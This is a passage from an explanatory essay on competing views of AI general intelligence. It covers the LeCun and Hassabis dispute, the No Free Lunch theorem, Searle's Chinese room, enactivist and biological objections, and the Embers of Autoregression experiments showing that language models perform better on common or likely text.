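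In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors set out their side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made humans specialists in the skills survival required, and that people think of themselves as general because they define generality by human tasks and then find that humans are good at them.

Goldfeder and colleagues first cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do much better at some things people find hard, such as playing chess, than at things people find easy, such as walking. They explain this by evolution. Walking was essential to our ancestors and chess was not, so a task can feel easy because we evolved to do it, even if it isn't simple. This is a good reason to distrust our sense of what is difficult, but a weaker reason to think that human abilities are narrow, because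 having evolved to walk doesn't prevent us from learning other things.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because a program on an ordinary computer can easily beat him. That is true, but LeCun's own explanation is that people lack the memory and speed to search enough possible moves. Someone who holds the second view can accept this, because less memory and speed is a difference in amount. Chess also provides an example of human breadth. Legg and Hutter noted that if someone changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it.

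In reply to Hassabis, Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. They argue that even if brains are, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

They are certainly right that brains can handle only a tiny fraction of what is logically possible, but the same is true of every finite system. Consider a rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts. A complete table of its answers would have about 10³⁰ entries, and most such rules have no description much shorter than the table. No brain or computer could learn one of these, and nobody would want to, because they have no pattern. Since every finite system has this limit, it doesn't show which systems are specialists. The relevant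 comparison is how much each system can learn of what does have a pattern.

Hassabis's argument from Turing machines is no better. With enough memory, a cheap laptop can compute anything computable, but that doesn't make it intelligent. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran questioned whether Turing would have applied his idea of universality to intelligence. He wrote that a universal machine can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly, and that the intelligence may be in the program it is imitating. People use the same kind of theoretical argument to argue that machines can match humans. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which holds that artificial general intelligence is impossible, replies that the argument "establishes nothing". That reply is right on this narrow point, because a machine that could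 do something with unlimited resources might never do it.

Hassabis had a better argument in the same exchange. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. This is evidence of what people have done with limited time and memory. It confirms that human minds are only loosely specialized for the problems our ancestors faced, though it doesn't show that humans can learn everything.

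The two sides may be closer than they sound. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", measured by how quickly a system learns new skills. They object to the word "general", but speed of learning across many tasks is itself a single scale, and it is close to what Hassabis means by the word. Their proposal also has the familiar weakness that they count only useful tasks but leave it to others to define usefulness.

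### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem. In the version that the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible problem.

A small example shows why. Ten objects each have a hidden label, yes or no, and a learner has seen nine of the labels. Two complete sets of labels fit what the learner has seen, one with a yes for the tenth object and one with a no. If every complete set is equally likely, the learner can guess the tenth label no better than by tossing a coin, even if the other nine were all yes.

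The important assumption is that every set is equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that, under this assumption, the cases a learner has seen carry no information about the others. If that were true, nobody could learn from experience, and specialists would do no better on average than generalists.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real-world data are nothing like random data. Random data almost never have a short description. At most about one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits. Real data usually have patterns that allow them to be compressed a great deal, and neural networks tend to favour simple patterns even before training. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, then used them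 to train networks designed for photographs. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks learned them well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their errors in new cases.

The theorem shows that no system can be good at every possible problem, and that a learner succeeds only if its assumptions suit the problems it meets. Both sides can accept this. Hassabis does, and Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by giving simple environments more weight. But the theorem doesn't show that useful assumptions must be narrow. The assumption that simple patterns are more likely works for planetary orbits, grammar and airline delays. The theorem also doesn't establish how specialised people are, which we can find out only by studying them.

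Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, it will have almost none for each, so a specialist will outperform it. They expect an AI that only folds proteins to fold them better than one that also folds laundry. They may well be right about the best possible performance at one task. But their argument depends on the assumption that learning one task does little for the others, and they acknowledge that related tasks can help each other as well as compete. A specialist's advantage also doesn't rule out general ability, just as a decathlete can be generally fit and still lose to a specialist sprinter.

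### The claim that current models already qualify

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) argue that language models already have general intelligence, which LeCun says even people lack. Their commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, uses a common definition, by which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Humans are the clearest example, while a pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it can only do arithmetic.

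Chen and colleagues look for breadth, or ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, or strong performance within those areas, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for their university. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no person has either. They divide the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a Turing test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that this was more than we ask of one another.

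Chen and colleagues also think that a system can be intelligent without working like a human brain. Belkin's phrase "more kinds of minds than we had previously entertained" sounds like the first view, but the two views are compatible because the different kinds may all have the capacity they describe.

Other people who believe in general intelligence disagree about whether current models have it. Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models generally intelligent if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he said they still lacked some abilities, including learning from experience.

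Much of this disagreement is about whether the speed of learning is part of intelligence. Critics often point out that a child learns a concept from a few examples while a language model needs vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. Their reply works if intelligence is what a system can do now. If it is the speed at which a system picks up new skills, as Goldfeder and colleagues propose, the player who took a year is more intelligent. People who agree on the facts about a model could therefore call it highly intelligent under the first definition and much less so under the second.

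Some critics reject the evidence itself. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argues that we know the mechanism by which language models generate text, and that it explains their behaviour without needing to assume intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin likewise denies that behaviour alone is enough to show intelligence. However, if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the mechanisms of the brain, Vannacci's standard would wrongly imply that people aren't intelligent.

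The philosopher Daniel Story raised a more awkward objection in a comment on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do. But when critics say that a system without a body can't do some of those tasks, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring a body is a human-centred bias. Story finds this puzzling, because their definition was already human-centred.

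Chen and colleagues could point to the word "almost" in their definition, which allows a system to miss some human tasks, but they would then need to say which ones, and why controlling a body is among them while solving equations isn't. They can't settle this by appealing to what a typical person does alone. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ greatly in education, culture and access to tools, and concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison rather than a formal property. If Chen and colleagues give up the human list, they need another way to decide how much each task counts. Legg and Hutter's weights would provide one, but somebody would first have to choose the reference machine.

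## Third view: intelligence or understanding needs a living body

Supporters of the third view think a machine could match us at every task and still not be intelligent, or at least not understand anything. They think machines lack whatever makes something a mind, and so don't belong anywhere in the space of possible minds. They disagree about what machines lack. The philosopher John Searle thought it was a physical power of brains, while the biologist Johannes Jaeger connects it with the need to stay alive.

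A useful test case for the third view is a robot that has to find its own power, notice damage and replace its worn parts, and that stops for good if it fails. Some arguments for the view would rule out intelligence or understanding even in this robot. The arguments that would not rule it out are objections to how engineers build machines at present.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story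 never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants.

Searle imagined doing the program's job himself:

1. He is alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and for choosing which symbols to hand back.
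3. Unknown to him, these people call the batches a script (the background information), a story and a set of questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers.
4. With practice, he gives answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's.
5. He still doesn't understand a word of the story.
6. A computer that runs the program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

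In the room he also answers questions about English stories. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English words.

Searle later reduced the argument to a few premises, summarized in *Searle*, from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville (SIUE). A program consists only of syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their form. Minds have semantics, in that their thoughts are about something. Syntax isn't enough for semantics, because the same symbols and rules could be about hamburgers or the weather, and nothing in them determines which. Searle concludes that no program is enough for a mind.

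Searle said that his argument didn't depend on the details of Schank's program, so we can run the same thought experiment with a large language model, where the rules would be arithmetic. A model that uses 100 billion weights at each step needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one piece of a word. At one operation a second, this would take Searle more than 6,000 years, and he would know no more Chinese at the end. But a process on this scale is unlike anything we have experienced, so our intuitions about it aren't very reliable.

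### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise everything and work outdoors, so that the entire system was inside him. He would still understand no Chinese, so he concluded that the system couldn't either.

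That last step is doubtful. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a finger can be light though the man is heavy. Supporters of the reply can say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the second system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that is what the man knows about the symbols, and the two sides are disputing whether the system knows more.

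Searle had a stronger argument when he said that good answers alone don't prove that the second system understands. He added that if they did, we might have to credit his stomach with understanding, since we can describe digestion as information processing too. That comparison is less convincing, because a stomach can't answer questions about a story, however we describe it. The thought experiment shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but not that nothing in the room understands.

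The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot, with a camera and working arms, so that its symbols are connected to things in the world. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. His answer has the same weakness as before, because he again looked for understanding only in the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also points out that, even if Searle was right about language, a sophisticated robot might have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding any language.

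### The causal powers of brains

Other critics proposed a program that simulates every firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons. Searle imagined a man running this program by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He argued that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He concluded that the simulation copies the brain's pattern of activity but leaves out its causal powers, meaning whatever in the brain's physical processes produces understanding.

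Searle argued that brains produce thoughts that are about things, so anything else that does the same must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He thought we could find out which materials have those powers only by investigation, just as we would have to investigate whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. He allowed that Martians might think with different chemistry, and that an artificial nervous system could think if it were sufficiently like ours. He also held that a machine can think, because we are such machines.

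Searle therefore left open the possibility that nonliving things can understand. His target was functionalism, Putnam's view of mental states. But he never identified the causal powers that understanding requires, and until somebody does, we can't examine a computer chip and find that it lacks them. His case against computers depends almost entirely on the Chinese room thought experiment.

If the robot in the test case did everything by running a program, Searle would deny that it understood anything, even if it had to look after itself. The man inside it would receive a low-battery signal as just another symbol he didn't understand. But Searle would accept a robot whose materials had the right causal powers, whether or not it had to repair itself.

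### Having something at stake

Enactivists think self-maintenance is decisive because minds grow out of the activity by which organisms keep themselves alive. Evan Thompson, a leading enactivist philosopher, describes living as sense-making. In one of his examples, sugar is just a molecule until there is a bacterium whose metabolism can use it. For the bacterium, sugar is food, so its surroundings contain something good.

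In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) describes what this activity involves in a single cell. The cell makes its own proteins and fats, which fold and assemble properly only if the chemistry inside the cell stays within narrow limits. A membrane and the proteins that carry substances across it keep the chemistry within those limits, and the cell has to make these too, so each process depends on the others. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A candle flame lacks it, because the flame keeps going while it has fuel but doesn't build its own parts.

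The argument from cells to minds begins with the fact that an organism falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself. Some things therefore help it and others harm it, whether or not it is aware of them. This gives it a goal that nobody assigned, and that goal determines which information matters to it. A program, in contrast, has nothing at stake, because its operators can always load it again. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm always acts on somebody else's behalf.

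Survival explains well why anything matters to a bacterium, but it explains less completely what matters to people, who care about prime numbers and sometimes die for a cause. Enactivists can reply that such concerns developed out of simpler ones. That may be true, but if goals can become so detached from survival, it isn't obvious that a system must start from survival to acquire them.

The robot in the test case would have something at stake, so the basic enactive argument doesn't exclude it. For Jaeger, finding power and swapping parts wouldn't be enough if people had supplied the robot's sensors, motors and goals. The robot would have to make its own hardware to suit its own goals. This would take much more flexible materials than we have, and computers that don't separate hardware from software as present ones do. He thinks this is unlikely any time soon, and that if artificial general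 intelligence ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory. However, he also says that living matter differs from other matter in its organisation, not its ingredients, so a robot organised like a cell would meet his main condition whatever it was made of.

### Whether a machine can work out what is relevant

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make the stronger claim that no algorithm can fully do what an organism does when it picks out what matters. They distinguish between small and large worlds. A game of chess is a small world, because the rules fix every possible move and define what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where clues are scarce and often misleading, and nobody has listed the features that might matter.

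What matters also depends on the organism. At the scale of a paramecium, a single-celled creature, water is as thick as syrup and the creature has to drill its way through, while a porpoise glides through the same liquid. Relevance therefore depends on both the water and the organism, and the organism does not make it up.

Their main argument is a regress. Suppose a program has to plan a journey across a city. It needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a set of facts to consider. It can ignore the colour of the buses but not a bus strike. A second program could choose the relevant facts for it, but that program would need its own set of facts, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't solve the problem, because you have to recognise what kind of situation you are in before you know which rule to use. We can't define relevance in advance either, because what is relevant in different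 situations has no property in common.

Organisms do pick out what matters. Jaeger and colleagues explain this as a process of adaptation, in which an organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another. Their simplest case is a bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from toxins. It understands neither, and responds as it does because of trial and error over many generations.

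This example weakens the regress argument. The bacterium didn't frame its own problem, because natural selection had already settled what it would respond to. Training could stop the regress in the same way. Nobody gives a language model a list of relevant facts, and gradient descent strengthens whatever helps it predict. Jaeger and colleagues object that people still set the model's task, if only indirectly. They are right, but their objection is about where the machine's goals come from. It doesn't prove that a machine with a goal can't compute what is relevant to it.

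The car wash question described earlier is a small test of relevance, because the question leaves out the fact that matters. Most models failed it, but a few passed every time, and some people failed it despite having living bodies.

Jaeger and colleagues also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued mathematically that no computer model can completely capture a system whose parts all produce one another. Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-producing processes, and that researchers have known this since John von Neumann's work on cellular automata (grids of simple cells that follow fixed rules), but he thinks the imitation always leaves something out. Even if it does, a program that missed part of what a crow can do might still solve many problems. Jaeger and colleagues themselves stress that organisms get by with solutions that are just good enough, so it would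 be odd to demand completeness from a machine.

Jaeger's predictions about ability have become harder to defend. He listed seven abilities that general intelligence requires and said that algorithms were concerned only with reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four were common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity and creating new ways to represent what one knows. He wrote that a purely formal system contains no double meanings, yet present-day chatbots can explain puns and often ask what an unclear request means. He could call this mimicry, but that would be a claim about what lies behind the behaviour rather than about what machines can do.

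Jaeger and colleagues would exclude the self-maintaining robot if an ordinary computer controlled it, because they think its algorithms could deal only with a small world. If the robot instead built itself as a cell does, they would no longer call it a machine, since they use that word for physical systems that carry out algorithms.

### Seth on consciousness and life

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this biological naturalism. People can easily mistake it for the third view, but Seth separates consciousness from intelligence, for which he borrows Legg and Hutter's informal definition. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won a Berggruen Prize in 2025, he describes intelligence as mainly about doing and consciousness as mainly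 about being. He accepts that we can reasonably credit AI systems with some form of intelligence.

Seth's case for a link between consciousness and life starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Many of these predictions are about the body and help keep quantities such as heart rate and blood oxygen where they need to be. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are what this regulation feels like from the inside. Single cells also have to keep themselves alive. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. An exact silicon replacement for such a neuron would need a metabolism too, so he doubts that we can separate what a brain does from what it is.

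Seth also warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing, writing that "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." A simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a kind of computation, and he thinks it probably isn't. The point resembles Searle's remark about causal powers, but Seth doesn't extend it to intelligence in general. Because intelligence is a matter of what a system does, a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may count as the real thing, just as computers really do play chess. He allows that some forms of intelligence might depend on biological processes that nobody can simulate well enough, but only as a possibility.

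Seth acknowledges that he has no conclusive argument and that his view is in the minority. Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. In the test case, a robot could predict its own temperature and battery charge and act in time to keep them within safe limits, which is at least a simple version of what Seth describes in animals.

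Seth's argument allows such a robot to be intelligent, but whether it could be conscious is less certain. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines grow more like brains or living things, and he doesn't insist that life be carbon-based. In *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a reviewer at Meditations on Digital Minds reads him as open to consciousness in AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". A robot that only recharged itself would probably not qualify, but one that continually rebuilt its own materials might.

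### The alien on the radio

Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body a human-centred bias. They support this with examples that Daily Nous quotes. We would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Chen and colleagues also deny that an intelligent system needs goals of its own. The Oracle of Delphi, if we think of it as something that gives correct answers only when people consult it, would be intelligent even though it never acted on its own initiative.

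In the comments on the same page, Will Conner replied that they had misunderstood the objection, which is that general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hardly anyone thinks that intelligence needs a human body, and many people call some molluscs intelligent. Hawking doesn't count against the objection, since he had a body and acted in the world with the help of technology. Conner also complained that the examples show at most that the alien and the brain are intelligent, not that they have general intelligence.

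The alien is a weaker example than it seems, because we assume that it has a life away from the radio. We imagine a creature that learned about its world by dealing with it, and the brain in the vat presumably once had a body. Tim Maudlin made a related point about evidence when he said he would more readily infer intelligence from the behaviour of a silicon-based alien than from the same behaviour in a computer, because the alien presumably evolved somewhat as we did, while a large team of engineers built the computer. So the examples show that a mind can do without a visible body for a time, but not that it could develop without ever having interacted with a world.

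Conner's version of the objection gives up much of the third view. If adaptive feedback is what matters, a system can get it without being alive. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a different repair already adapts to feedback, although its surroundings consist of files and its operators usually set the task. A robot would receive much richer feedback, and it would meet Conner's condition for a body even if technicians did all its maintenance. However, Conner also thinks it plausible that general intelligence requires a system to form new goals and carry knowledge from one area to another.

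### Living things as a model for machines

In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Giovanni Pezzulo and Michael Levin agree with Jaeger about what is special in organisms but still think machines can be intelligent. They start from a definition of intelligence that they attribute to the psychologist William James: "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it".

Their most striking examples come from bodies rather than brains. When researchers grew tadpoles with eyes on their tails, the eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw, without any further evolution. In newts, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a kidney tubule. If the cells are larger than usual, fewer of them form the wall, and if they are enormous, a single cell bends around itself to leave the same hole in the middle.

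Pezzulo and Levin compare minds by the size of the largest goals they can pursue, which they call the cognitive light cone. A bacterium's goals concern nearby sugar over a short time, while a person can work towards stable food prices in the next century. They treat this as a continuum and point out that a human being starts as an egg cell and develops without any step at which chemicals suddenly acquire a mind. Jaeger and colleagues, in contrast, draw a sharp line between living things and machines.

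The definition doesn't exclude machines, and Pezzulo and Levin think some AI systems and robots already satisfy it. Even simple sorting algorithms can show some flexibility, for instance by working around defective elements. A loop that steps through a list of numbers probably doesn't, but they want researchers to test such cases rather than rely on intuition.

Pezzulo and Levin agree with supporters of the third view that current AI systems still largely fail to match organisms, which set their own goals, keep learning throughout their lives and cope when their own parts change. But they treat these abilities as design principles that engineers can borrow. They recommend building machines from active, self-organising parts that keep reconstructing their abilities as conditions change. The self-maintaining robot is close to what they hope engineers will build. They wouldn't require it to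 be alive before calling it intelligent, but they would want to see whether it could still reach its goals after losing a leg.

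## Whether different training pressures produce different abilities

If the first view is right, we should be able to predict what a system will do badly from what it had to do in training. Biologists make predictions like this about animals. Clark's nutcracker, the seed-hiding bird described earlier, depends much more on stored food than its relative the scrub jay, so it should do better on tests of spatial memory. Balda and Kamil compared the two species in 1989 and found that it did.

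McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, applied the same method to language models. Autoregression means predicting each piece of text from what comes before it. They start from a system's goal, the examples it learns from and its computational equipment. For a language model, these are next-word prediction, text from the internet and a neural network. Problems are likely when people use the system for something else. The mammalian body, for example, evolved for walking on four legs, and walking on two strains the spine, which makes back pain more likely. McCoy and colleagues looked for similar problems in models that had learned to predict text and were then given puzzles to solve.

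### Why likely text should be easier

They made three predictions:

1. Models do better at common tasks than at rare tasks that are no more complex.
2. Models do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
3. Models sometimes do better when the question is a likely piece of text, but this effect is weaker.

These predictions are surprising because they cover tasks in which probability should make no difference. A shift cipher, for instance, moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy", and anyone who knows the shift can recover the word with certainty, however rare it is.

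Probability starts to matter if the decoding is slightly unreliable. By Bayes' rule, the most probable answer is the one with the highest value of

P(message | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor is how well the answer fits the coded message. The second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, before we look at the message. Suppose that the last word of a sentence is "bjy", and that the sentence so far reads "Are they now building a bridge of their". A perfect decoder gives "owl" a fit of 1 and "own" a fit of 0, so it answers "owl". A slightly unreliable decoder might give "owl" 0.95 and "own" 0.01. If "own" has a probability of 0.5 at this point in the sentence and "owl" has 0.0001, the products are:

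own: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

owl: 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095

The odds now favor "own" over "owl" by more than fifty to one. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did turn this "owl" into "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text will tend to behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does so.

### The 2023 experiments

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting and multiplication. Their clearest comparison is between two ciphers, one that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet and one that shifts it 12. Both require the same counting, but the 13-place shift is over 100 times more common in internet text because people on forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a 13-place shift as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When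 the same sentence was encoded with the 12-place shift, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The three most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with those shifts and fewer than 3 per cent with any other. It scored 82 per cent with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2, so the amount of counting can't explain the difference. Some of its wrong answers were famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. We should expect such errors from Bayes' rule, because a system that can barely tell how well an answer fits the message has only the probability of the text to guide it.

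The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of the other comparisons.

| Task | Common or likely version | Accuracy | Rare or unlikely version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 51% | Answer is a jumble of words | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | Answer is a jumble of words | 53% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Question is an ordinary sentence | 21% | Question is a jumble of words | 11% |
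| Making a word from a list | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82 per cent) and descending order (80 per cent), which suggests that reverse order is not simply harder. Internet text mentions those two orders about equally often, but it mentions alphabetical order roughly 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.

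Counting shows the same pattern. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30, but only 17 per cent when there were 29. They think this is because people write the number 30 more often than 29. Even the 97 per cent may not reflect careful counting, since in one published example GPT-4 answered "30" for a list of 29.

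McCoy and colleagues also expected models to do poorly on tasks where people rely on having a body. They asked GPT-4 to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, which is easy for anyone who has a keyboard to look at. It got no sentences right. When the prompt included a typed-out keyboard layout, it still typically made eight mistakes per sentence. Even with a list of every replacement, it got only 12 per cent of sentences right, so the lack of a body can't be the whole explanation.

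These experiments show that some things were harder for the models than others, not that the models couldn't do them. McCoy and colleagues mostly used simple prompts and chose tasks on which they expected errors. They also didn't test people on the same questions, so the results don't establish how unusual the models are. People correct unlikely text too. In a 2013 experiment, participants who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would show most of the same effects, but more weakly.

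They had good reason not to start with tests designed for people. Many tasks have one right answer and many wrong ones, so any two systems that do well will look alike. A test built around typical human mistakes will also miss mistakes that people never make. An examiner might not think to check, for example, whether a pupil who can decode "own" can also decode "owl".

### The effect in later models

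In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to five models. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests a more general method, but it still did noticeably better with a shift of 13. McCoy and colleagues conceded that next-word prediction may not be the only objective with these effects. Any system that learns from statistics would probably do better at common tasks, and any system that models text would probably favour likely sentences. The results are therefore evidence that training affects how well models perform on different tasks and text, but they don't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

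OpenAI's o1 offered a better test, because its developers had also used reinforcement learning to train it to reason step by step before answering. If training pressures shape abilities, this extra training should help with puzzles, but some traces of text prediction should remain. McCoy, Yao and colleagues found both in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). o1 did far better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, and in the original tests it handled rare and common versions about equally well. But its decoding accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely.

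The difference between common and rare tasks returned when the questions were harder. o1 decoded ordinary sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but did worse with 12 when the sentences were unlikely. It also sorted words better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order when every word began with "i". Even when o1's accuracy was nearly the same on two tasks, the length of its reasoning could differ. It made words from first letters with 100 per cent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 per cent, but reasoned at much greater length about the second letters.

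Studies from 2025 and 2026 found similar patterns in other models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested GPT-4o with a shift of 12. In the condition where it did best, the model got 36 per cent of natural-text messages exactly right, compared with 20 per cent of random-word messages. *CipherBank* (2025) found that models made many errors on people's names in some harder ciphers. This fits the prediction, because names are difficult to guess from context, but *CipherBank* attributes the errors to weak symbolic reasoning and poor tracking of long sequences.

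*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way of generating better instructions for models. In its tests, which included several reasoning models, the instructions helped most with the less common shifts. This suggests that a model's performance can fall short of its competence, a distinction Ku and colleagues borrow from psychology. They warn that a model may fail because of how a question is worded rather than because it lacks an ability. If better instructions alone improve a model's decoding, it already had some of the ability it needed. Training pressure may therefore affect how easily a model uses a method as well as whether it has learned one.

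All these models are now well behind the best. As models approach perfect scores, accuracy will become less useful for detecting the effect, so researchers will have to use harder questions or, as they did with o1, measure the length of the reasoning.

### Where models do better than people

The evolutionary argument also implies that a system should be unusually good at what its training rewarded, and language models are better than people at predicting the next word. This has become a problem for psychologists who use models to study reading. People slow down at words they don't expect, so a model should predict where they slow down if its word predictions match theirs.

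*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes how models' predictions become more like people's early in training and then less so. One explanation is that models are trained on far more text than any person reads, so they can predict rare words that surprise people. But the predictions might still diverge if models were trained only on what an average person reads, since people's expectations don't exactly match the statistics of text.

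*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) proposes training models on less text, partly because they develop a better short-term memory than ours only after a lot of training. It also suggests changing the objective so that a model gets some credit for predicting a word close in meaning to the correct one. Both proposals assume that different training pressures would produce a model that reads more like a person. Models also become less like people during training, which supports Karpathy's claim that the objective matters more as optimisation continues, at least for predicting words.

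### Griffiths on human limitations

Thomas Griffiths, who took part in the cipher experiments, had already given a matching account of people in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He argues that three limits determine the kinds of problem human minds have to solve:

- **Time.** People have only one lifetime to learn in, so they have to learn from few examples.
- **Computation.** People can't add more brain when a problem is hard, so they have to break it into parts and be selective about what they think about.
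- **Communication.** People can't copy what they know directly into someone else's head. They have to use language and teaching, which let knowledge build up over generations.

Machines have looser limits than people, since engineers can give a model more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, run it on more processors, and copy its weights exactly. A model will usually see a word thousands of times, so it is under less pressure to learn it from two examples. On this account, a child's fast learning and a model's slow learning are both reasonable given their circumstances.

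The account also implies that machines would become more like people if they had similar limits. Engineers can test this by restricting a model's data, as the proposal about reading would. Machines already have some limits, since computing power costs money and a model can take in only so much text at once.

Psychologists often explain people's reasoning errors by their limited mental resources, but language models make some of the same errors. Ku and colleagues describe tests of whether GPT-4's probability estimates are consistent, such as whether the probabilities it gives for an event happening and not happening add up to 1. GPT-4 broke rules like this in much the same systematic way as people do. Language models, like people, also more readily judge an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. Models may have learned these errors from human writing, in which case different pressures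 on the models themselves won't always produce different weaknesses.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the changing profile

A weakness that comes from training should shrink when the training changes. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a useful case because models improved at it quickly. It consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. At launch, people could solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. The gap seemed to be a clear result of different pressures, since animals have to explore unfamiliar surroundings and predicting text gives little practice at exploring.

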